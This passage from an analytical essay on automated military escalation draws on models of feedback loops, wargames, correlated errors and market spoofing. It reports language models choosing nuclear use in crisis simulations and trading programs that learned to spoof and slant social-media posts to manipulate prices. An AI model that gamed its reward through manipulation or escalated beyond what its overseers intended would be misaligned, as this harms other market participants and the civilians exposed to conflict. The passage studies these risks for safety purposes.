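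Unmanned weapons could make restraint less risky. Altmann and Sauer report that supporters of autonomous weapons argue a machine could wait before returning fire because it has no instinct for self-preservation. It may be worth losing a drone to check whether an attack is real. But someone has to program the drone to wait, and a military that expects a real attack has good reasons not to.

### Two ways a chain could grow

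A military system would have the same flaw as the mutual fund's selling algorithm if it based the size of its response on a count that its own responses increased.

Suppose a base launches two interceptor drones for every hostile drone it detects, but its sensors mistake a fraction *q* of its own interceptors for hostile drones. If *E* real attackers approach, the number of interceptors, *D*, climbs towards

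*D* = 2(*E* + *qD*), or *D* = 2*E* / (1 − 2*q*).

A base that launches two interceptors at each apparent attacker will launch 20 against ten attackers if it identifies everything correctly. If it mistakes a quarter of its own interceptors for attackers, it launches 40, and if it mistakes 40% of them, it launches 100. At 50%, it keeps launching until it has none left. The Patriot shootings of 2003 show that automated defences do mistake friendly aircraft for threats, although Patriot had no rule like this one.

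Better identification would fix this loop, since it runs within one force. A loop between two forces can grow without any errors. If each side launches drones in proportion to the other's, the numbers can rise even when both sides count correctly. The preset thresholds in Velez-Green's cyber scenario work in much the same way.

A chain could also grow as defences fail, much as offers to buy vanished in the 2010 flash crash. If five air-defence batteries could each stop 12 drones a minute, together they could stop an attack of 50 a minute. But if one battery ran out of interceptors, or switched off its radar to hide from missiles that home in on it, the other four could stop only 48, and two drones a minute would get through. If those drones destroyed another battery, 14 a minute would get through, and after one more loss, 26 would.

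Simulations of drone battles suggest that defences can fail this abruptly. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated a red swarm attacking a valuable target and a blue swarm defending it. Each drone fired at the nearest enemy and was more likely to destroy it at close range. In one battle, each side had 40 drones with identical weapons, and red destroyed the target and every blue drone. The only difference in behaviour was that red drones steered around enemy drones and blue drones did not.

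When Clark and colleagues varied the number of defenders, the share of attackers that survived dropped from nearly all to nearly none around a critical number. For defenders whose weapons have at least 0.6 times the attackers' range, that number is roughly

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = 5*e*<sup>−1.8*R*<sub>d</sub>/*R*<sub>a</sub></sup> × *N*<sub>a</sub> × (*λ*<sub>a</sub>/*λ*<sub>d</sub>)<sup>0.6</sup>,

where *N*<sub>a</sub> is the number of attackers, *R* is weapon range, *λ* is rate of fire, and the subscripts a and d stand for attackers and defenders. As a rule of thumb, a successful defence needs twice *N*<sub>eff</sub>. Against 50 attackers with the same range and rate of fire, that comes to about 83 defenders. Defenders that fire twice as fast but have only two-thirds of the range need about 99. At very short ranges, the critical number rose by a factor of 10 to 100, so a defence that loses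 range can fail even if it keeps all its drones.

These figures depend heavily on the modeller's choices. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), a version of the model in which destroyed drones kept influencing how the others moved predicted that 21 defenders could stop 50 attackers with longer-range weapons. Two versions that accounted for the losses predicted that it would take about 52 and 65 defenders. Clark and colleagues have not checked their results against real drones.

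A collapsing defence does not by itself escalate a war, because one side loses without the attacker's weapons needing to react to anything. The war would escalate if the losing side had programmed its remaining weapons to fire before the enemy could destroy them.

### A simple model of reply and counter-reply

In a simplified model of the loop between two forces, each side answers with *g* times the activity it perceives, where activity could mean shots, launches or intrusions. If side A starts with one unit, B answers with *g* units and A then answers with *g*² units. The loop gain is therefore A's *g* multiplied by B's.

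If *g* is 1.2 on both sides, each round trip multiplies activity by 1.44, and ten round trips multiply it by about 38. If *g* is 0.8, each round trip multiplies activity by 0.64, and after ten, about 1% of the starting level remains. The two sets of rules would look fairly similar on paper, since under one each side returns slightly more activity than it receives, and under the other slightly less.

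The loop's stability depends only on the product of the two sides' *g* values, so one side can keep it stable by itself. If B answers with 1.2 times what it perceives, activity still dies away as long as A answers with less than 0.83 times what it perceives. Most automated defences now in service send nothing back at the attacker, so their *g* is zero, which breaks the loop.

Whether a person can intervene depends on how long a round trip takes. The table is based on the assumption that a person needs 20 seconds to notice the exchange and stop it.

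| Time per round trip | Round trips in 20 seconds | Activity when the person acts, *g* = 1.2 | Activity when the person acts, *g* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 10 | 38 times the start | 1% of the start |
| 10 seconds | 2 | 2.1 times | 41% |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1.4 times | 64% |
| 10 minutes | 0.03 | No reply yet | No reply yet |

With a ten-minute round trip, the person has more than four minutes to spare before the other side's first reply. The rules are just as badly designed as in the two-second case, but someone has time to override them. Twenty seconds is optimistic, though, since a minute was not enough for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

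#### Limited ammunition

No force can keep multiplying its fire. Suppose each side has 100 missiles, A opens with ten, and both answer with 1.2 times what they perceive. The salvos, rounded to whole missiles, then go as follows:

| Round | A fires | B fires | A has left | B has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 90 | 88 |
| 2 | 14 | 17 | 76 | 71 |
| 3 | 21 | 25 | 55 | 46 |
| 4 | 30 | 36 | 25 | 10 |
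| 5 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The ammunition limit reduces the damage in a fast exchange but doesn't give anyone time to think. The two sides fire 200 missiles, instead of the about 2,250 they would fire in ten round trips without the limit. But if a round trip takes two seconds, both sides run out nine seconds after the first launch, and the person who needs 20 seconds is too late to save any missiles. With ten-minute round trips, the same exchange lasts 45 minutes.

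The example leaves out missiles destroyed before launch. Those losses would normally weaken each reply, but they could strengthen it if either side had a rule to use its weapons before losing them.

#### Misperception

Now suppose both sides have cautious rules, with *g* = 0.8, but each counts three attackers for every two that exist. Each answers with 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times the real activity, so the exchange grows again. Neither government has approved an escalatory rule, and each would conclude from its own records that it had replied with less than it received and that the other side was escalating.

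False alarms can instead sustain an exchange at a constant level. Suppose both sides count real shots accurately but also detect one imaginary shot before every reply. With *g* = 0.8, the exchange settles at four shots per reply, since 0.8 × (4 + 1) = 4, and continues indefinitely. It would reach that level even if neither side had ever attacked.

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has published a measured *g* for a real force, and a real one would be unlikely to stay constant. A system might ignore small provocations and respond massively to a larger one, or its commanders might change the rules after the first deaths. The model is useful for showing which facts would matter: how strong each reply is, how accurately each side counts, how long a round trip takes and how much each side has left to fire.

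### Wargames and simulations with automated forces

Nobody appears to have published a simulation of two automated forces that approaches the detail of the market models. Such a simulation would need error-prone sensors, rules about when to fire, limited ammunition, and commanders who learn of events late. Researchers could then run thousands of encounters and count how many escalated. The swarm models represent movement and weapons in detail, but their drones are already at war and cannot hold fire, and no outside forces can join in.

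Other studies of autonomous forces address different questions. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) simulates two nations competing to build such forces, a much slower process than an exchange of fire. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapts a commercial tabletop game to see how remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles would perform in small battles between US and Russian troops.

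#### RAND's "thinking machines" game

The closest test of the flash-war idea is a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The game was set in a future where China was the strongest power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

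The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, summarizes the sequence of moves. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China used submarines and drones to keep Japanese merchant ships in port, and an unmanned cargo ship was sunk.

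Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The Japanese and American forces then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew after taking damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

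RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation" in the game. Wong said the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. But the sequence of moves gives only limited support to the idea of a flash war. The players had time to be puzzled by the blockade and decide that China's behaviour had become unacceptable before they sank the submarine. Misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed.

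Wong had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. But the first human deaths made it "a different game". In the simple model, those deaths caused *g* to jump. Attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft can bring crewed forces into the fight, even though they may look like a safe way to apply pressure.

The game also gave some evidence that the mix of people and machines affects escalation. Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and sent machines into danger, which RAND considered the less escalatory arrangement. China left more decisions to machines but had more people in harm's way. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Japan and the United States' caution put them at a disadvantage because China could decide when to escalate. The mix of people and machines is a plausible explanation for what happened in this one game, but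 the sides differed in many other ways, and different players might have acted differently.

#### A game about rules for unmanned fleets

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) describes a later game, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, in which experts tested safety rules for unmanned ships, submarines and aircraft. In the scenario, set six years ahead, the United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines against China, and both powers deployed large unmanned fleets.

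The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China rejected or broke them. Tom Shugart, the former submarine commander who convened the game, argued that America would give up little, because it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway. The simple model supports this reasoning up to a point, since lowering one side's *g* lowers the loop gain whatever the other side does. But the game tested experts' judgement, so it can't show how real control software would behave in a close encounter.

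#### Crises played by language models

Language models have played crisis games many more times than people have played either of these. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-day game in which eight imaginary nations could each choose daily from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The experimenters scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and ran each combination of model and scenario ten times.

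None of the five models showed a statistically significant drop in its score over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 in a scenario that began without a conflict. In some runs, the score jumped by more than 50% in a single turn, and Rivera and colleagues found no reliable pattern that predicted these jumps. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models.

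In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

Payne's simulation also modeled misperception by occasionally replacing a player's chosen action with a more severe one, which the opponent could not tell was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of this rule, after it had already chosen extreme actions. Both accidents happened on the last turn of a game, so they show how an accident can turn a severe crisis into a catastrophe, but not whether the opponent's reply would have led to further rounds of escalation.

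None of these experiments measures speed. Rivera and colleagues assumed that actions take effect immediately, and Payne's players moved simultaneously, however long each took to decide.

The choices may also depend on how the experimenters set up the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers. Their AI players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when the experimenters told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The players could also make any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a list. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they could not tell which difference mattered. They think a few hundred runs of a single model, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately, could settle it.

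## Shared designs and simultaneous failure

If all of a country's air-defence units run the same software, one flaw can disable them together or make them all fire at the same harmless object. This is the danger of monoculture, in which many actors rely on the same algorithm, data or supplier. In strategy crowding, by contrast, actors arrive at similar behaviour independently, as in the model of traders who keep choosing the same few strategies. In a common shock, one event hits otherwise different systems, as when a solar storm disrupts radars from several manufacturers. Buying a second design reduces monoculture, but it does nothing to protect against a solar storm and does little to reduce crowding if both suppliers solve the problem in the same way.

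### Ten units and one flaw

Suppose a country has ten air-defence units and each fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* units fail is

C(10, *k*) × 0.05<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.95<sup>10−*k*</sup>,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units from ten. Adding the results for five to ten units gives about 6 in 100,000. If one shared flaw causes every failure, all ten fail together 5 times in 100, nearly 800 times as often.

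| Fleet of ten | At least one fails | Five or more fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 40% | 0.006% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Two designs, five units each, one flaw per design | 9.75% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| One design, one flaw | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The average number of failed units is the same in every row. The independent fleet has failures more often, but they nearly always involve only one or two units. Adding a second design makes a total failure much rarer but nearly doubles the chance of losing half the fleet, so it is worthwhile only if the remaining five units are enough.

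Even a small shared cause of failure greatly raises the chance of losing many units at once. If each unit still fails 5% of the time, but a fifth of that comes from a flaw that stops all ten, the chance of losing five or more is about 1%, still some 160 times what it would be if the units failed independently.

The same arithmetic applies if "failing" means shooting at something harmless. An opponent might accept one stray missile as an accident, but ten at once would look like an attack.

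### The losses of August 2007

On 7 and 8 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States lost record sums while the wider stock market was fairly calm. These quantitative funds used statistical models to choose shares. They bought shares they expected to do well and bet an equal amount against others, so that market-wide moves would largely cancel out.

Khandani and Lo (2007) could not see the funds' trades, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. It lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August and gained 5.92% on the 10th, although its daily returns had typically varied by about 0.5% the year before. Real funds had often borrowed to invest, which multiplied their losses. Many also reduced their holdings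 during the decline and missed part of the rebound.

Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds then sold too, which moved prices further. On this account, the problem was mainly crowding rather than a breakdown of the algorithms. There was also some monoculture, since different types of fund built their portfolios with the same commercial software.

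In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) found signs that market makers began pulling back on 8 August, which would have worsened the losses. They called their explanation speculative because they had no access to the funds' records. They had first assumed that some insiders knew what had happened, but now suspected that even the funds involved had not fully understood their situation.

The funds probably did not know how crowded their strategy had become. In August 1998, when a Russian default caused huge losses at other hedge funds, the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress. By 2007, far more money was following strategies like it. A military can check its own fleet for shared software, but would find it much harder to discover that a rival had independently adopted similar tactics. The 2007 losses built up over days, so similar behaviour can be dangerous even when people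 have time to think.

### Regulators' warnings about shared AI models

In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that shared AI models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing move together. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) described how a weakness in a popular model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. Firms' trading models might also lead them into similar positions and then make them react alike in a crisis. If many firms relied on the same few AI providers, they could lose a vital service at the same time.

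The Financial Stability Board (2025) later examined this dependence on a few suppliers. The Board's June 2026 consultation on good practice for financial firms also covered supply-chain concentration, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

These are warnings about what could happen. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that firms did not yet appear to be using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, though the risk could grow quickly. The Bank is building simulations to learn when AI trading agents would herd.

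An outage at a common supplier might leave a fleet of weapons unable to fire, while a shared error of judgement could make the whole fleet fire at once.

### Why a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

Monoculture can do harm even when no system fails. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own judgement or a more accurate algorithm available to both.

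In an invented example of the problem, one candidate is excellent and two are ordinary. Each firm, using its own judgement, ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 67% of the time, second 18% and third 15%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own judgement |
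|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 42.5% | 48.7% |
| Firm uses its own judgement | 41.6% | 44.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, the chance that one of them hires the excellent candidate is 85%, compared with 88% if both use their own judgement. With a shared ranking, the second firm takes the algorithm's second choice, whereas a second firm that judges the candidates itself may spot someone the first firm missed.

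Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen no matter how accurate the firms' own judgement is, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions always hold in one standard model of ranking errors. In another, the first condition never holds, and sharing an algorithm does no harm. The damage can also be small, such as about 4% in one of their examples.

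Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan report that when firms choose freely in models like this, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach. In their simulations, a single algorithm that averaged many independent estimates did slightly better than separate algorithms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found no grave risk to overall welfare in its own hiring model.

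These results concern the average quality of hires, but a fleet that performs better on average could still be more dangerous if its rare failures affected every unit at once. The theorem also assumes that two firms cannot hire the same person, whereas two air-defence units may have to judge the same aircraft. The benefit of an independent second assessment still applies to air defence, because a second unit that runs the same software on the same data adds no information.

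### How often language models make the same mistakes

Averaging many estimates helps only if their errors differ, and language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

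Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared error may not explain the whole difference.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported even higher agreement. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

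Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, based on how often other models that miss the same question agree on a wrong answer. People share biases too, so replacing the models with human judges would not guarantee independence.

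Exam questions are very different from radar signals, so these percentages should not be applied to missile defences. But they do show that buying from different suppliers may not provide much independence. Hammond and colleagues point out that few organisations can afford to build the most advanced models, that their training data overlap heavily, and that some models may learn from the output of others.

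### One side's fleet

Similar units in one side's fleet are more likely to raise a false alarm simultaneously, but only if many of them encounter the conditions that expose a shared flaw. For instance, the Patriot flaw that contributed to the loss of the Tornado mattered only when an aircraft's flight path resembled a missile's. Identical drones flying in formation are more exposed because they could all misread the same sun glint.

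Different software would not help if every unit received the same false track over a network. Different sensors might be more useful, for instance if an infrared camera had to confirm a radar detection. If each sensor gave a false alarm 5% of the time, independently, both would do so only 0.25% of the time. But if each also missed 5% of real attacks, requiring both to agree would raise the share of missed attacks to nearly 10%. A military that expected a missile attack might not accept that increase.

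A uniform fleet also has advantages. Its commanders have only one system to understand, and engineers who find a flaw can fix it in every unit. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring, where discrimination may be easier to detect if every decision comes from one ranking.

### Opponents that use the same model

Opposing forces could have similar systems without agreeing to, for example by adapting the same open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An ambiguous event might then mislead both sides at once.

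In the earlier model of reply and counter-reply, an exchange between two cautious sides grew when both overcounted attackers by half. If only one side overcounts, each round trip multiplies activity by 0.96, and the exchange slowly dies out. Suppose each side has a 10% chance of overcounting in a crisis. Both would overcount 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if the errors came from a fully shared flaw.

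On the other hand, a shared model could make the opponent easier to predict, which would ease Scharre's worry about secret algorithms. A navy with a copy of its rival's model could run a planned exercise through the model and change the plan if the exercise was classified as an attack.

The test would be reliable only if the navy also knew the rival's instructions, additional training, sensor data and rules for opening fire, because two copies of one model can behave very differently if those differ. The rival would have good reason to hide these details, since an opponent could exploit them.

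Opponents that use the same model seem more likely to be misled by a shared flaw than to use their similarity to predict each other. The flaw can mislead both sides even if neither knows that they share a model, but a side can use the similarity only if it knows about it.

### The price of diversity

Militaries have practical reasons to standardise. Units with different systems may struggle to exchange data, and they need separate spare parts and training. Each additional design also makes testing harder. With one design, engineers only need to test how it interacts with copies of itself. With two designs there are three pairings to test, and with ten there are 55, not counting encounters among three or more.

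Concentrating testing on one design could make it much more reliable. If better testing cut the failure rate of a uniform fleet from 5% to 1%, the chance of losing five or more units would also be 1%. That is about the same as for the mixed fleet in which each unit fails 5% of the time and a fifth of those failures come from a shared flaw. Diversity would reduce this risk more than the extra testing only if less than a fifth of failures were shared, and the evidence from language models gives reason to doubt that using different suppliers would achieve this.

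Differences between systems can also create new problems, as the two Amazon sellers' mismatched pricing rules did. But making two systems alike is safe only if their shared behaviour is safe when both do it, and matching rules can be worse than mismatched ones. If each seller had charged 27% more than the other, the textbook's price would have risen by about 61% a day, more than twice as fast as it did.

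Hammond and colleagues suggest using a variety of models, watching for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually. Gradual updates are probably the cheapest option for a military. A force with ten units could install new software on two and keep the old version on the other eight until it had seen how the two behaved. This would limit the damage from a bad update, but not from a flaw in the original design, which all ten units would still share.

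## Spoofing in markets and baiting of automated defences

A shared flaw is dangerous even if nobody knows about it, but an opponent who finds it can trigger it on purpose. Traders have long done something similar by spoofing, or placing orders they intend to cancel, to create a false impression of demand or supply. The military counterpart is baiting, or sending an adversary's automated system false or provocative signals so that the system's reaction harms its owner.

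### Why false orders work

An order to sell is evidence that somebody wants to sell. If far more people are waiting to sell than to buy, the price is more likely to fall, so many trading programs compare the two sides of the order book. A common measure is the imbalance,

*I* = (*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*),

where *B* is the quantity buyers want and *A* is the quantity sellers offer. It runs from −1, when there are only sellers, to 1, when there are only buyers.

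*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the imbalance predicted prices on one day of Nasdaq trading in June 2012. For Microsoft, the price would on average rise about a quarter of a cent more in the second after a book with only buyers than after a balanced book. For Apple, Amazon and Google, the imbalance predicted almost nothing. A quarter of a cent is very little on a $30 share, but a program that trades thousands of shares many times a day can profit from it.

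False orders can fool any program that uses waiting orders to decide whether to buy or sell. In Paddrik and colleagues' simulation of the E-mini market, each fast trader has a 50% chance of buying when 300 contracts are waiting on each side. If a spoofer adds a false order to sell 900, that chance falls to 20%, because buy orders now account for only 300 of the 1,500 waiting contracts. The fast traders start selling, and the spoofer buys from them at a lower price, then cancels the false order.

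The main risk is that someone accepts the false order first. Spoofers therefore try to keep other people's orders ahead of theirs.

Cancelling an order is not suspicious in itself. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that traders cancel 95% of Nasdaq limit orders, and that half of all orders last less than a second. US law therefore defines spoofing by the trader's intention, as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

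### The Sarao case

Navinder Sarao traded E-minis in London, partly from his home in Hounslow. In 2015 a US grand jury charged him with ten counts of commodities fraud, ten of price manipulation, one of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, and admitted making at least $12.9 million from false orders between 2009 and 2014.

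Three-quarters of the money came from a program that typically placed five large sell orders at successive prices, starting at least two ticks above the best selling price. When the market moved, the program moved the orders too, usually within half a second, so buyers rarely reached them. A second program kept a false order at the back of the queue. Whenever somebody joined behind it, the program added one contract to the order, which sent it to the back again under the exchange's rules. Sarao also manually placed orders for 2,000 contracts, the largest size the exchange allowed, and cancelled most of them within two seconds.

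On 6 May 2010, Sarao ran the first program for more than four hours. Its orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the E-mini book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The program changed these orders over 81,000 times, and other traders bought only 81 contracts from them. Sarao cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

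The false orders were therefore gone when the price collapsed, but they had been there for the first eight minutes of the mutual fund's sale and may have discouraged buyers. The CFTC also claims only an indirect effect. It says Sarao's orders contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which contributed to a loss of liquidity, which in turn contributed to the crash along with other events. Sarao admitted this in a settlement. His admission is good evidence of what he did and intended, but he was in no better position than anyone else to know what caused the crash.

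Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, tested the claim by rebuilding the order book millisecond by millisecond. In the hour before the crash, sell orders built up only at prices well away from the best one, where orders had almost no relationship with later price changes. The three concluded that Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that the fund's sale in a nervous market was enough to explain it. They could not rule out that some programs looked for signals in the orders far from the best price and stopped trading because of them.

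Sarao could make a lot of money from spoofing even if distant orders hardly affect prices, because he needed only tiny movements. He ran the first program about 3,650 times and gained an average of roughly $2,650 each time. One tick on an E-mini contract is worth $12.50, so a one-tick move on about 210 contracts would have been enough to earn that amount. One tick was about 0.02% of the price, while the E-mini fell 6.4% in the crash. Sarao's profits therefore show that spoofing worked, but they are weak evidence that it could cause a crash.

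A court ordered Sarao to pay more than $38 million and banned him from trading. He faced up to 30 years in prison, but in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked the judge not to add prison time because he had helped them catch other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

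### The value of information that others can fake

Traders could defeat spoofing by ignoring the order book, but they would lose the genuine information in it. Wang and colleagues used an agent-based model to compare these costs. Some of their simulated traders relied only on their own estimates of what the asset was worth. Others also learned from recent orders. A learning trader who wants to buy estimates the chance that a bid at price *P* will succeed as

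(bought + offered) / (bought + offered + failed),

where "bought" counts past purchases at *P* or less, "offered" counts offers to sell at *P* or less, and "failed" counts bids of *P* or more that nobody accepted.

Suppose the first two numbers add up to 10 and there were 10 failed bids, so the trader estimates a 50% chance that a bid will succeed. If false bids add another 40 failures, the estimate drops to 17%. The trader therefore bids more, and the price rises. In the model, the spoofer kept a false order for 200 units just below the best bid, although the average book held only 12 or 30 units on each side. Wang and colleagues assumed that the spoofer could react instantly, so nobody accepted the false order.

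The spoofer raised prices. In markets with 28 traders, the learning traders together lost an average of 184 units of profit, about 1% of the gains trading could have produced. With 65 traders they lost 238, or about 0.5%. Traders who ignored the order book gained 19 and 40 units respectively, because they could trade with those the spoofer had misled.

Wang and colleagues then let traders change strategy until none could do better by switching. Fewer traders now learned from the order book, but in most markets some still did, which left those markets open to spoofing. In one market with 28 traders and fairly stable values, total gains were about 18,200 without a spoofer and 18,076 with one. When nobody could use the order book, total gains fell to 16,929, a drop roughly ten times as large as the one caused by the spoofer.

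Markets with less stable values could do much worse. In one of them, the only stable outcome with a spoofer was for everyone to ignore the order book, and total gains were 16,774, whereas they could reach 17,947 without a spoofer. Most of the harm in such a market comes from losing the order book as a useful source of information, rather than from the false trades themselves.

Partial defences worked better than ignoring the whole order book. When an exchange hid the best price on each side, spoofing often became unprofitable, and other traders lost little if values were fairly stable. In a volatile market, hiding the best four prices made traders stop using the order book. Traders could also ignore only the orders behind the best price, where the spoofer placed its false orders, but a spoofer can respond by moving them. *The Effect of Liquidity* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that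 spoofing was much less profitable and did less harm in markets with many genuine orders, which are harder for false orders to outweigh.

### Programs that learn to manipulate

Sarao set out to deceive people. A program trained only to make money may learn to manipulate prices without anyone intending it.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put such a program in a simulated market with ten fast traders that read the order book and a thousand traders that did not. The program learned by trial and error that spoofing was the most profitable strategy. It found the sequence of actions itself, but Byrd had given it only six to choose from, including placing a bid just below the current price, cancelling it and refreshing it. He had already checked that a spoofing strategy built from these actions would make a profit. When he trained the program to avoid patterns that a separate detector classified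 as spoofing, it still made money, though less.

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a later experiment in which a trading program chose the mood of social media posts that a language model wrote for it. Another simulated trader read the posts and traded on them. The program learned to slant the posts to its advantage, and its average profit was 50% higher than that of a version that could not post. Profits rose for seven of the nine securities and fell for the other two. Byrd measured these profits on the training data, and the trader that read the posts could not learn to distrust them.

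In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) studied a "pump and dump", in which a trader drives a price up and then sells. In their simulated market, a trade of size *v* moves the price by an amount proportional to *v*<sup>0.1</sup>. Twenty purchases of one unit therefore push the price up by 20 steps, while a single sale of 20 units pushes it down by only about 1.35. Their program learned to buy 20 times and then sell everything at once. This strategy was profitable at moderate volatility, but at high volatility no method they tried made a reliable profit.

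The program had help from a reward formula that favoured buying over selling at each step, and from a rule that forced the program to end with no holdings. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign in the formula, the program learned to sell first. The experiment shows that a program can learn to exploit such a market from limited data, but it is weaker evidence that a program rewarded only for its final profit would learn to do so.

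Even so, several research groups have now observed manipulation with different programs and markets. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a review, concludes that spoofing by trading agents "arises often" in simulations. *Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) argues that conditions on Nasdaq would favour spoofing, and that each of a program's actions may look innocent until the program combines them in a particular order. The program's owner might not be breaking US law on spoofing, which requires intent, not just recklessness.

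Nandi and colleagues gave two Claude models ordinary trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions, and none of the sessions triggered an alert for a spoofing pattern. One of the models refused all 240 requests to design a spoofing strategy. But these models had not learned to trade by maximising profit, and simple search programs in the same study found order patterns that got past the spoofing rules.

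A military program could learn to bait in a similar way. If its designers rewarded it for making enemy radars switch on, it might learn that flying towards a border works well, without representing how the other government would interpret the flight.

### What an attacker can gain by baiting

Attackers can bait a defence to make it reveal itself. In June 1982 Israel sent decoy drones towards Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired 57 missiles at the drones, while other drones recorded the radar signals, according to MiGFlug's *Operation Mole Cricket 19*. The Israeli air force then destroyed 19 batteries without losing an aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002), though MiGFlug puts the number of batteries at 29. People operated the Syrian batteries, so baiting does not depend on automation,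 but an automated battery might be easier to bait if it reacted the same way every time.

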